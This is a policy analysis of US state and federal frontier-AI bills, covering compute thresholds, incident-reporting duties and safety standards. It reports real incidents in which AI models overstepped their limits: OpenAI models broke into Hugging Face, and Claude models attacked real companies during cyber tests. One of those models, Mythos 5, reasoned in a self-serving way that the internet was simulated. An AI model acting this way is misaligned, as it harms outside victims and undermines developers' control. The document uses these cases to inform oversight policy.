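| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with over 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Largely the same | The same |
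| What they publish | Safety framework (large developers); transparency report for each new model | Largely the same | The same, plus a redacted audit report and a summary of it (large developers) |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Whistleblowers | Ban on retaliation, notice of rights, anonymous internal channel | No section on whistleblowers | Similar to California |
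| Enforcing body | Attorney General | Attorney General and Department of Financial Services | Attorney General |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million; $3 million for a repeat violation | $1 million; $3 million for a repeat violation |

The Future of Privacy Forum puts New York's maximum penalty for repeat violations at $3 million, but Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes a cap of $1 million per violation.

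The annual audit is the biggest difference between Illinois and the other two states. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, a large developer chooses and pays its auditor, but neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor is allowed to see unredacted documents and must say whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a redacted copy and send that copy to the state.

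The audit checks compliance. If an auditor reported that a company had faithfully followed a weak plan, the company would have met its obligation. Strangely, the state officials who are supposed to enforce the law have no clear right to the full report, because the law lets the company redact the copy they request.

### What SB 53 has produced so far

Many of the documents that SB 53 requires existed before the law. The legislature found that the major developers had already made safety frameworks an industry practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. In December 2025, days before the law took effect, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework written for it, which covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, sabotage by AI systems and loss of control.

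Within weeks, in February 2026, a watchdog group called the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken SB 53 by releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that OpenAI's framework required. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability as "high", and the Midas Project read the framework as requiring safeguards against misbehaviour by the model itself at that level. OpenAI replied that the requirement applied only if the model could also act autonomously over long periods, and said it was confident that it had complied. The allegation is not a legal finding, and only California's Attorney General can take such a case to court.

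Official evidence should start to appear in 2027. From 1 January, the Office of Emergency Services must report every year on the incidents it has reviewed, and the Attorney General must do the same for whistleblower complaints. Both will combine the figures and remove names, so readers may learn how many incidents there were but not which companies had them.

### Plans that companies write for themselves

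An obvious objection to these laws is that the regulated companies write most of the rules. A developer must define when a capability becomes dangerous, but it can set that threshold high. It must describe its precautions, but no official has to agree that they are adequate. SB 53 also gives a large developer 30 days to publish a material change to its framework and the reasons for it, so a company could apparently drop a safeguard, release a model, and disclose and explain the change weeks later.

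Supporters answer that once a developer has to publish a safety plan, the state can punish it for breaking that plan. John Bailey argues this in *Regulating the Frontier* (American Enterprise Institute, 2026), which calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can. Before SB 53, a developer that quietly abandoned a safety commitment risked bad publicity and perhaps a deception case. Now California's Attorney General has to show only that a large developer didn't follow its own published framework, not that anyone was harmed. It also helps that SB 53 lists topics the framework must cover. OpenAI may have had no duty to report the Hugging Face break-in, but its framework had to address the risk of a model getting around oversight during internal use.

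That is a real gain, and it shows that these laws are not empty. It also gives companies a reason to promise less. Breaking a precise commitment can cost a company $1 million, but a sentence about "considering appropriate measures" is almost impossible to break. The argument over GPT-5.3-Codex was about what OpenAI's own wording meant, and any competent lawyer will have learned from it to write vaguer commitments. The fine is also small, since $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for even the smallest company that counts as large. However, a prosecutor might find several violations in one episode, and the embarrassment might hurt a company more than the fine.

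A better defence of SB 53 is that it was only meant as a first step. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue that legislators may entrench bad rules if they act too early, but people may get hurt if they wait. A disclosure law produces evidence for better rules later. (One of the writers, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, now works at Anthropic, which has an interest in how strict those rules are.) They also concede a good part of the objection by saying that California needs stronger outside evaluation and fuller information about serious incidents.

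### California's recommendations of November 2026

In September 2026 Newsom signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for certifying independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that assess AI models for safety. He also signed AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors. Later that month he issued the State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), citing AI agents that had defeated security protocols and apparent attempts to make bioweapons with AI. According to LAist's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026), the order revived parts of the bill he had vetoed two years earlier.

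The results appeared on 18 November. California's Government Operations Agency wrote the recommendations after consulting the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts, among them Alondra Nelson, who ran the White House science office under Biden, and Gillian Hadfield, a Johns Hopkins professor who works on AI regulation. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) sets out the main proposals, which go beyond SB 53 in these ways:

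- The state would set baseline safety standards. Under SB 53 each large developer sets its own.
- Independent testing and verification would be compulsory throughout training, development and deployment. SB 53 only makes large developers describe how they use outsiders.
- Companies would need verified procedures for containing and shutting down a model, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. SB 53 has no such power.
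- Companies would have to report more kinds of safety incident.
- The state could cap recursive self-improvement, which the governor's office describes as a model designing its own successor without human input. SB 53 does not mention it.

The first three bring back much of what was in SB 1047 but left out of SB 53, and the standards and emergency orders go further than SB 1047 did. The cap on self-improvement is new and will be the hardest to write. Companies already use AI to build AI, so the legislature would have to decide how much human involvement would keep a project under the limit, and how an inspector could tell.

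The Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026) gathers reactions only from supporters. In it, Thomas Woodside of the Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, says that the report calls for evaluators embedded in the companies and for a state power to require corrective action. AVERI, the auditing organisation, welcomes a change that would let heavy spending on AI research make a company "large" regardless of its revenue. That would close a gap in SB 53, under which a start-up could spend billions on training and escape the main duties until it earned $500 million. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that the report leaves the legislature to decide who chooses and pays the verifiers. That decision could determine how independent they are, because a firm that depends on a developer for next year's contract has a reason to be lenient.

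None of this is law yet, and Newsom leaves office in January. AVERI wanted him to call a special session or use his existing powers instead of waiting. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to work quickly with the legislature on standards, independent verification, incident reporting and shutdown authority. He said the companies "do not get to grade their own safety". He did not mention a cap on recursive self-improvement in his statement.

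## Which companies and models would a federal law cover?

The main frontier AI proposals would not cover most AI companies. The FRONTIER Act, the June draft it was based on, and Hawley and Blumenthal's S. 2938 all apply only to developers whose models take more than 10^26 operations to train. They differ on whether company size should also matter and on who could change the threshold later.

### What a law could measure

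Congress can base the law's coverage on training computation, company size or measured capability. Training computation has the practical advantages described earlier, but it is only a rough guide to what the finished model can do.

Company size usually means revenue or spending, which accountants already track. A size test also spares small companies duties they couldn't afford. But size is a rough guide to danger, because the test could miss a small team whose model helps with bioweapons and cover a rich company whose model is harmless.

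Legislators worry about capability, which the classified hacking benchmark under Trump's June order measures directly. But capability is awkward to write into a statute. Nobody can test a model that doesn't exist yet, so a developer might train one for months with poor security before learning that the law applied to it. Scores also depend on the testers' effort, because a model will usually do better with better tools and more time. A developer that runs its own tests therefore has a reason not to try very hard.

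S. 2938, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, bases the requirement that developers take part in government testing on computation. It also defines "artificial superintelligence" by capability. A system qualifies if it can work autonomously for long stretches, match or exceed people across most cognitive tasks, and potentially modify itself in ways that could plausibly get around human control. It also qualifies if someone could easily modify it to do all this. Engineers could disagree about whether a given system fits, but no company's obligations depend on the answer. The definition only determines what the Department of Energy studies and advises Congress about.

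### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The FRONTIER Act would use both computation and company size to determine which companies and models it covers. The tiers below come from the text Obernolte introduced in the House in July, before Trahan proposed her revisions.

| Tier | Training computation | Gross revenue, preceding 36 months | AI development spending, preceding 36 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | More than 10^26 operations | No minimum | No minimum |
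| Large frontier developer | More than 10^26 operations | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | More than 10^26 operations | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion |

The duties grow with each tier, from basic reporting at the bottom to continuing assessment by a licensed outside body at the top. A developer's tier can change on the first day of any month, as the 36-month window moves forward. Spending includes the cost of training, security and evaluation, however it is classified in the company's accounts, so a developer can't lower its total by recording a cost as a long-term investment.

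Affiliates' revenue and spending count too, which stops a company from splitting itself into small pieces. (The bill's definition of an affiliate mentions only control "through an intermediary". Read literally, it leaves out a parent that owns a developer directly, which is presumably a drafting slip.)

The June draft in the U.S. House of Representatives used the same computing threshold but measured a company's size only by its revenue in the previous calendar year. A company needed more than $50 million to count as a frontier developer and more than $500 million to count as a large one. A start-up could therefore have trained one of the world's most capable models and had no obligations under the draft until the year after its revenue passed $50 million. The July bill fixed this by removing the revenue minimum for the lower tier. Its $50 million threshold for large developers is also easier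 to reach than the June draft's $50 million threshold for frontier developers, because it counts revenue over three years instead of one.

S. 2938 would cover companies of any size. It also does not require a model to be general-purpose, so a system trained only to forecast the weather would count if it used enough computing power. The bill's "developers" include anyone who "designs, codes, produces, owns, or substantially modifies" an advanced system for commercial use, so a business could apparently become a developer by buying a model.

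### Working out whether a model is over the line

Engineers estimate training computation with a rule of thumb:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the fragments of text it learns from. The 6 is the approximate number of operations a computer performs for each parameter on each token. Prediction takes about two, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameter takes about four more.

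Suppose a company trains a model with one trillion (10^12) parameters on 15 trillion (1.5 × 10^13) tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × 10^12 × (1.5 × 10^13), or 9 × 10^25 operations. That is 10 percent below the threshold of 10^26 operations, so the model is not yet a frontier model.

The company then improves the model with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. If this takes another 2 × 10^25 operations, the total reaches 1.1 × 10^26, which puts the model above the threshold. The FRONTIER Act counts both stages because its definition includes "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other substantial modification". Otherwise a developer could avoid the law by splitting its training into stages that each stay below the threshold.

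Reaching the threshold of 10^26 operations would take 30,000 chips a little over three months, if each chip averaged 400 trillion useful operations a second, which is far more computing power than a hobbyist has.

Using a model's advertised size in the formula can overestimate its training compute, because many large models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and only those parameters belong in the calculation. If the trillion-parameter model used 50 billion parameters per token, its initial training would take about 4.5 × 10^24 operations, less than a twentieth of the threshold.

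The computing used in reinforcement learning is harder to count, because a model may generate thousands of attempts before training adjusts it. The bill's definition leaves unclear whether the computing used for those attempts counts. For a model at 9 × 10^25 operations, including it could determine whether the law applies.

### A developer with $3 billion to spend and little to sell

The FRONTIER Act counts a developer as "large" only if it meets minimums for both AI spending and revenue. A developer that has spent $3 billion on AI over the past 36 months and earned $20 million in revenue would not qualify, because it has spent three times the minimum but has less than half the required revenue. If it has trained a model above the Act's threshold, it would have only the bottom tier's duties, which include neither a published safety framework nor an annual audit.

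The same company would have had no duties under the June draft, and it would avoid the heavier duties under California's SB 53. S. 2938, however, would impose the same requirements on it as on the richest developer in the country.

This kind of company is plausible, since investors have put billions into AI laboratories that had no product. Daniel King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation who strongly supports the bill, sees the same gap in the top tier, where a research venture could spend well over $10 billion before earning anything. He wants Congress to let either revenue or spending put a developer in the top tier.

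That would close the gap, but it might also cover some odd cases. A supermarket chain with $5 billion in sales would become a very large frontier developer if it trained a single model just over the threshold, even if it spent little else on AI. A test based on spending alone looks better. It would cover the research venture and exclude the supermarket, and a company that has spent $1 billion on AI can afford an audit whether or not it has customers.

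### When dangerous models fall below the line

A more serious weakness of a fixed computing threshold is that developers keep finding ways to get more capability from less computing. The research group Epoch AI has found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score falls steeply every year, though the rate varies widely between benchmarks.

Those prices are for running a model, while the bills count the computing used to train one, so the rates don't carry over directly. But part of the saving comes from small models that match older, larger ones, and small models often take less computing to train too. A developer can also train a small model on a large one's answers, which gives it much of the large model's ability for a fraction of the computing.

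If the computation needed to train a model with some dangerous skill fell by two-thirds a year, a rate used here only for illustration, a skill that takes 3 × 10^26 operations today would reach the fixed threshold of 10^26 in a year. In two years it would take a third of that. Smaller developers could then build a model with that skill without being subject to the law.

The FRONTIER Act lets the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security raise the computing, revenue and spending thresholds, but not lower them. At least every two years, the official must review whether an increase is warranted. The official must choose the thresholds best suited to covering the models and developers that present catastrophic risk, taking into account "advances in algorithmic and hardware efficiency". Being unable to lower the thresholds makes this harder, because more efficient algorithms are mostly a reason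 to lower the computing threshold.

King proposes that officials be able to move the computing threshold in either direction. This seems right because Congress is slow, and a developer just below the threshold could release a dangerous model long before an amendment passed. There is also a reasonable case for letting officials only raise the threshold, since that assures small companies that the law won't be extended to them without a vote in Congress and prevents an agency from expanding its own authority.

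Under S. 2938, the Energy Secretary can propose widening or narrowing the definition of an advanced system, but the change takes effect only if Congress approves it by joint resolution. That requires a vote in both chambers and normally the president's signature, so it is hardly easier than passing a new statute. The bill also asks the Secretary to recommend ways for regulation to keep up with more efficient algorithms.

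Other critics fear a low line would cover too many companies. In October 2026 David Sacks, a technology investor who has advised Trump on AI, attacked a draft bill written by Anthropic that puts the line at 10^25. He warned that it would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). By the rule of thumb, a model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would fall just under that line, at 9 × 10^24. Computing gets cheaper every year, so Sacks has a point that ordinary start-ups may eventually train models of this size.

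How much that would hurt them depends on what the law requires of companies that exceed the threshold. Anthropic had been circulating the draft to lawmakers before Politico published it. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) judges the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act despite its lower threshold.

A fixed computing threshold will therefore cover more unremarkable models as computing gets cheaper, and it can miss dangerous ones as methods improve. To catch the dangerous models it misses, King suggests also counting a model as a frontier model if it scores high enough on any one of several benchmarks chosen by the Commerce Department. This is the best available answer, but somebody has to run the tests. A developer below the threshold would have no reason to volunteer a high score, so Congress would have to require some testing of smaller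 models or rely on officials to notice the dangerous ones.

### Regulating companies instead of models

Some of these difficulties disappear if the law regulates the company instead of classifying each model. A developer may produce dozens of versions in a year, and the most dangerous may be one that it never releases. OpenAI's model broke into Hugging Face during internal testing, when the company's security and supervision mattered more than any release decision. Rules for the company could cover all of its development and testing, including that of small models trained on the answers of large ones.

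The FRONTIER Act's sponsors also defend company-based tiers as a way to spare smaller businesses. In Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026), Rep. Scott Franklin, a Florida Republican, said the bill recognises that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way" and focuses on a handful of companies.

The bill is only partly company-based, however. A large developer's safety framework has to cover each of its *frontier* models, which are still defined as those trained with more than 10^26 operations. A very large developer could therefore leave a dangerous model trained with 5 × 10^25 operations out of its framework, whereas a fully company-based law would cover that model.

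The objection to relying on company size is that a model's danger does not depend on its developer's budget. As training costs fall, a small company could build a model as dangerous as a large company's and face much lighter oversight. A size test also gives a company near a threshold a reason to hold back spending for a few months, though one with billions in funding is unlikely to slow down just to avoid an audit.

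Sen. Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which appeared in the first week of December, leans towards regulating models rather than companies. Developers would need government approval before releasing an advanced model, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). The SAFE AI Act, now a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before public release or internal use. It would therefore cover unreleased models while still checking each model individually. A statement from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs promised that the SAFE AI Act would "adapt as the technology changes", but a threshold that officials could only raise would make that promise hard to keep.

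### Open-weight models

The definitions in the FRONTIER Act and S. 2938 do not exempt open-weight models, while the White House's August framework excludes them. S. 2938 lists releasing an open-source system as a form of deployment. The FRONTIER Act defines deployment as making a model available to others for "use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", which fits publishing the weights fairly well. It also lists releasing weights among the changes that can count as a "substantial modification" of an existing model.

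The revenue condition could still help open-weight developers. A company that gives its model away may earn very little from it, so it could spend billions developing a model, publish it in a form nobody can withdraw, and stay out of the "large" tier.

It is less clear who counts as the developer once other people change the model. The maker of the model that took 9 × 10^25 operations might publish its weights while it is still below the threshold, and another company might then download them and add 2 × 10^25 operations of its own training. The June draft counted later training by "the developer of such model". The July bill counts the original run together with the training a developer applies to "a preceding foundation model", so the second company seems to become a frontier developer after doing less than a fifth of the total training.

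On that reading, a start-up that lightly fine-tuned a published model already above the computing threshold might also become a frontier developer. The bill's definition of a frontier developer suggests otherwise, because it covers a company that trained a model "using" the required amount of computing, and the start-up used almost none. Congress could settle this by setting a minimum amount of computing that a company must itself add to be covered. But stripping the safeguards from an open-weight model takes very little computing, so anyone who did so would fall below almost any minimum.

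## What would developers have to disclose, and when?

The FRONTIER Act would make every frontier developer publish a report when it releases a model and tell the Commerce Department about serious incidents within 72 hours. Large developers would also have to publish a safety framework, register with the department, and report regularly on the risks of models they use in-house. Much of this comes from the state laws. Several times in 2026, a model got out of a test and into someone else's computers, but the bill leaves unclear whether a company must report such an incident.

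### The FRONTIER Act, duty by duty

The disclosure duties are in Section 4 of the text that Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives. "Large developers" here includes very large developers.

| Duty | Who must do it | Deadline | Who receives the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Large developers | One year after the bill becomes law, or 90 days after a company becomes large, whichever is later | The public |
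| Register | Large developers | The same, then every year | The Under Secretary, who publishes a list of registered companies |
| Publish a transparency report | All frontier developers | By the release of a new or substantially modified model | The public |
| Report a critical safety incident | All frontier developers | 72 hours after learning enough to reasonably believe it happened | The Under Secretary, and state attorneys general who opt in |
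| Report an incident that puts lives in imminent danger | All frontier developers | 24 hours after discovery | A law enforcement agency |
| Summarise catastrophic risks from internal use | Large developers | Every three months, or on another schedule the Under Secretary accepts | The Under Secretary, and state attorneys general who opt in |

A company must explain in its framework how it decides that a capability has become dangerous, how it tests each model for such capabilities, and how it uses the results to decide whether to release the model or use it in-house. The framework must also cover the security of unreleased weights, the company's use of outside assessors and its response to serious incidents. The list mentions the developer's "mitigation" of risks but, unlike California's list, does not explicitly require the developer to describe its precautions.

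The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security could fill that gap when setting minimum requirements for frameworks, a task that California's SB 53 assigns to no one. For example, the official might require companies to name their tests and the results that would delay a release, which would discourage the vague promises that SB 53 tends to reward. A company might dispute the extent of this power, since the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes the bill's rulemaking authority as "narrow". As under SB 53, a company could also change its framework and wait up to 30 days to publish its reasons.

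Each release must come with a transparency report that gives basic facts about the model, such as its intended uses and the languages it supports, and the results of any catastrophic risk assessments the developer carried out under its framework. A company below the "large" tier needs no framework, so it may have no such assessments to report. The developer in the previous section with $3 billion to spend and little to sell could therefore release one of the world's most capable models with a report that contains little more than the basic facts.

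A developer does not have to publish a transparency report for a model it keeps in-house or shares mainly so that others can test it. If it releases a model confidentially for security reasons, it can delay publication but must send the report to the Under Secretary immediately. The bill bans knowingly false or misleading statements in transparency reports, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. The ban doesn't cover frameworks or incident reports, though a separate federal law already makes it a crime to lie to the government.

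A large developer would need a current registration to develop, release or run a frontier model. To register, it would file its names, addresses and contacts, pay a fee, and disclose its owners. A privately held company would have to list everyone who owns at least 5 percent or has done so in the past five years. A publicly traded company would list only owners of 50 percent or more, so most would list nobody. No official would have to approve the filing, so registration would not be a licence in the usual sense.

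A developer may redact what it publishes to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, "risk-prevention mechanisms", public safety or national security. As in California, it must explain its redactions and keep the full text for five years. It must also send an unredacted copy to the Under Secretary, which California does not require.

Incident reports would be confidential from the start. The developer would have to give the date, explain why the event counts as a critical safety incident, and say whether it involved internal use of a model. The Under Secretary could require more information by regulation. Members of the public could submit reports too, but the Under Secretary would have to review only those from developers. From January 2028, the Under Secretary would send Congress an annual summary without company names.

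### Deadlines in the June draft and other proposals

The June draft, called the Great American AI Act, would have given developers 15 days to report most incidents and 24 hours to report those that put lives in imminent danger, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)* from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan. California also has a 15-day deadline, while the July bill's 72-hour deadline matches those in New York and Illinois. Reports under the June draft would have gone to CAISI, and the summary mentions no registration duty. The draft's release reports were otherwise much like those in the July bill.

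The AI Incident Reporting Act, which Rep. Nathaniel Moran introduced on 25 June, would give developers seven days to report. The bill covers dangerous capabilities as well as security breaches and safety incidents, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). A company might therefore have to report that its model could help with a weapon even if nobody had tried to use it that way. The Commerce Department would decide which models the duty covers and would have 48 hours to tell congressional leaders about the most serious reports.

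The SAFE AI Act would require safety frameworks, incident reports and greater transparency, but the announcement from Rep. Sara Jacobs's office gives no deadlines. Rep. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican co-sponsoring the bill, said companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before their systems are widely used. Beyer's AI Foundation Model Transparency Act would make developers publish summaries of their training data, according to Legisletter's *AI Regulation*. The transparency report in the FRONTIER Act would not have to include such a summary.

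The White House has also called for incident reporting. In October, Anthropic disclosed that a model had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website after the practice form it was supposed to fill in failed to load. A new White House task force, the Super Intelligence Force, responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and later put a Pentagon official in charge of designing a process for this, according to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026). No statute backs this demand, and the incident practices that NIST and two security agencies published in October are voluntary.

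### Would Anthropic have had to report its break-ins?

After OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into Hugging Face, Anthropic searched the records of its own hacking tests. It described three incidents in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) and a fourth in a September report, *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. In each test, a Claude model had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of information. Anthropic told the models they had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with Irregular, the firm that built the tests, had left the connection open.

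- Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. Fifteen real systems ran it, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.
- Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that had the same name as its fictional target. It recognised that the company was real but carried on.
- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it realised that the company was real.
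- An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems in January, after trying and failing to abort its task.

If the FRONTIER Act had been in force and all four models had exceeded its computing threshold, Anthropic would have had to report any of these events that met one of the bill's four definitions of a critical safety incident.

The access-to-weights category covers anyone accessing, changing or copying a frontier model's weights without permission. Nothing in Anthropic's reports suggests this happened. The models stole other organisations' data, which this category does not cover.

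*Harm from a catastrophic risk.* The victims were harmed, and an autonomous cyberattack is one of the kinds of incident the bill lists, but a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage. The most serious impact Anthropic identified in July was access to several hundred rows of a company's data.

*Deception of the developer.* The model must have used deception to get around its developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence or evade oversight. Mythos 5 comes closest to meeting this test, because its reasoning repeatedly claimed that the internet was simulated, despite strong evidence that it was real. When Anthropic later gave the transcript to one type of automated monitor, that reasoning led the monitor to the same conclusion. This looks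 more like self-serving reasoning than an attempt to deceive Anthropic, although tests of the model's internal state gave weak evidence that it was less confident than its reasoning suggested.

The answer depends on the "loss of control" trigger, which the FRONTIER Act does not define. None of the rules that the Under Secretary must write would define it either. California counts a loss of control only if someone dies or is hurt, and its officials said that the Hugging Face break-in fell below the state's reporting threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The bill has no such injury requirement, so what developers must report would depend much more on how the phrase is interpreted.

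On a broad reading, Anthropic had lost control, because its models were attacking strangers' computers without its permission and it could not have stopped attacks it did not know about. On a narrower reading, a developer loses control only when a model resists or escapes that control. These models were pursuing the task Anthropic had set, on machines that it or its partner could have switched off.

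*Congress moves at tech pace*, a 2026 post from the Canary Institute, interprets the bill as covering any model that breaks out of its testing sandbox. That would include OpenAI's models, which escaped by exploiting an unknown software flaw. It fits Anthropic's models less well, because they used a connection that people had left open. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a third case that is even less like an escape. In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet after the testers had deliberately given it access.

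The broad reading is probably closer to what the sponsors intended. One sponsor says in the July announcement from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan that an incident like OpenAI's "shouldn't stay behind closed doors". But a court would give more weight to the text than to a press release, and a company that didn't want to disclose an incident could reasonably argue for the narrow reading. The Canary Institute wants Congress to define the phrase, which would be easy to do. The definition could, for example, cover any model that acts on outside systems without its developer's authorisation, whether or not it had to break out first.

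If the duty did apply, the deadline would have been tight but manageable. Anthropic had identified the first three incidents by Friday 24 July, so its report would have been due on Monday 27 July. It notified Irregular and the affected organisations that same Monday, three days before it told the public.

### Near misses and incidents a company should have noticed

The 72 hours start only when a developer learns what happened, so a company would have less to report under the bill if it monitored its models badly. The earliest of the first three incidents dated from April, and the fourth from January, but Anthropic would have missed no deadline in the months before it looked for them. Neither of the two victims it could reach in July had noticed anything.

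The revisions Trahan proposed on 19 November address this by covering incidents that a developer should have known about. They also add near misses, meaning events that could have caused serious harm but did not.

Anthropic's account shows how the first change might work. The company conceded that it and Irregular could have reviewed their records more thoroughly, and that live monitoring would have helped reveal the problem sooner. A regulator could cite those admissions. But there is an enormous amount of material to search. Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 test runs and still missed the fourth incident. A later one covered roughly 481 million transcripts, of which automated filters flagged 9.2 million for closer review. Congress or the Under Secretary would have to say how much searching is reasonable. Otherwise, companies will find out that they searched too little only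 when a prosecutor says so.

The case for reporting near misses comes largely from aviation, where pilots and others who promptly report a mistake can usually avoid punishment, so regulators hear about a weakness before it kills anyone. A near-miss rule would also make the meaning of "loss of control" matter less, since a model that hacks a stranger's computer has at least come close to causing serious harm. The 20 visa applications are harder to classify. They did no damage and could hardly have led to a disaster, but they show a model ignoring the limits of its task, which is useful for a regulator to know. But a definition that includes every such event would overwhelm officials with trivial reports.

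A quick report is also likely to contain mistakes. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of alignment, and said the models had believed they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew much of that, concluding that the models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. The bill lets developers amend their reports, which helps. But as the Canary Institute points out, it doesn't give the Under Secretary the power to demand documents or question staff about an incident. METR, an independent evaluation group, is investigating Anthropic's incidents with wide access to transcripts and employees, but only because Anthropic agreed to it.

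### Secrets, attackers and empty reports

Disclosure duties could expose trade secrets, such as how a company builds and tests its models. They could also weaken security, because a detailed account of how a model got past its safeguards could help someone else do the same. The bill addresses both risks fairly well where publication is concerned, because incident reports stay confidential and developers can redact the documents they publish.

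The government's own copies are a bigger worry. The Under Secretary would hold unredacted versions of the documents developers publish, along with reports on the developers' worst failures and the risks of their unreleased models. Foreign intelligence services would want them. The bill limits access to officials who need the information, but state attorneys general can opt in to receive the incident reports and internal-use summaries, which could put copies in dozens of offices with uneven security. Congress could reduce the danger by letting states read the most sensitive reports on a federal system instead of keeping their own copies.

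Critics on the other side expect companies to disclose too little. A developer writes its own plan, as in California, and can redact anything that would expose its "risk-prevention mechanisms", which may be what an outside expert wants to read about. Even honest reports may be impossible to compare. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that comparable transparency reports under a federal framework OpenAI has proposed would depend on evaluation methods that do not yet exist.

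The Under Secretary's minimum requirements could help, and even a weak framework gives journalists and rival experts something to criticise. But a company can only disclose what it has found. Anthropic admits that its checks before release did not warn it of misbehaviour this severe, so even a truthful transparency report on Mythos 5 would have left it out. Incident reports are therefore more valuable than release reports, because they describe what a model has done.

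### Can Congress compel this speech?

The First Amendment limits the government's power to make people and companies speak. Courts are more lenient when the government requires factual disclosures in commercial settings. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed Ohio to make lawyers disclose certain costs in their advertisements, and said that states could require "purely factual and uncontroversial information" of this kind if the burden was reasonable. If a disclosure requirement goes beyond that, the government has to justify it under a much stricter test.

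A company's assessment of whether its model might help kill 50 people looks more like an opinion on a disputed subject than a factual disclosure such as the model's release date or supported languages. The most troublesome precedent for the FRONTIER Act is *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), in which a federal appeals court ruled that California had probably violated the First Amendment by making online businesses assess how their services might expose children to harmful content. The court applied the First Amendment even though those assessments went confidentially to the state, so confidentiality alone will not protect the Act's reports from a First Amendment challenge.

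A good reply is that the California law made companies judge the harmfulness of lawful speech and plan to reduce it, while the FRONTIER Act is mostly concerned with physical harm and crime and would require companies to disclose which tests they ran on their own products and what they found. Federal law has long required similar disclosures in other industries. Manufacturers, for instance, generally must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission within 24 hours of learning that a product has a dangerous defect.

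That comparison best protects incident reports, because they describe events. Frameworks and risk assessments are more open to challenge, particularly where the danger is that a model will explain how to make a weapon, because a developer could argue that the law then targets information. Congress could lower the risk of a challenge by requiring developers to publish their test methods and results, but not to predict a catastrophe.

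A successful court challenge could leave the country with fewer rules than it has now. The FRONTIER Act would displace state laws on transparency and incident reporting, whether or not the federal duties survive in court. The Canary Institute notes that if judges struck down only the federal disclosure requirements, the state rules would stay displaced and nothing would replace them. Congress could prevent this by adding one sentence to the bill.

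## How safe would a model have to be, and who would check?

Under the FRONTIER Act, a frontier model would be safe enough if its expected benefits outweighed its catastrophic risk. Government-licensed private bodies would judge whether the largest developers met that standard. Developers in the tier below would need only an outside auditor to check whether they had followed their own safety plans. The bill goes further than California, New York and Illinois, which set no minimum level of safety. But its standard is easy to meet, and a company that failed to meet it could often keep its model on the market.

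### Benefits against catastrophic risk

The standard appears in the bill's definition of "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". In the text that Obernolte introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, precautions are adequate if they ensure that a model's "anticipated benefits" outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of each. The natural way to apply this is to compare expected values:

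expected loss = probability of the disaster × damage if it happens

Suppose a model brings $50 billion of benefits a year and has a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing a $1 trillion loss. The expected loss is 0.001 × $1 trillion, or $1 billion a year. The benefits are fifty times as large, so the model passes easily.

The same model would still pass if it were far more dangerous, because its expected loss would not equal its benefits until the chance of disaster reached 5 percent a year. At that level, a model that ran for ten years would have about a 40 percent chance of causing the disaster at least once (1 − 0.95^10).

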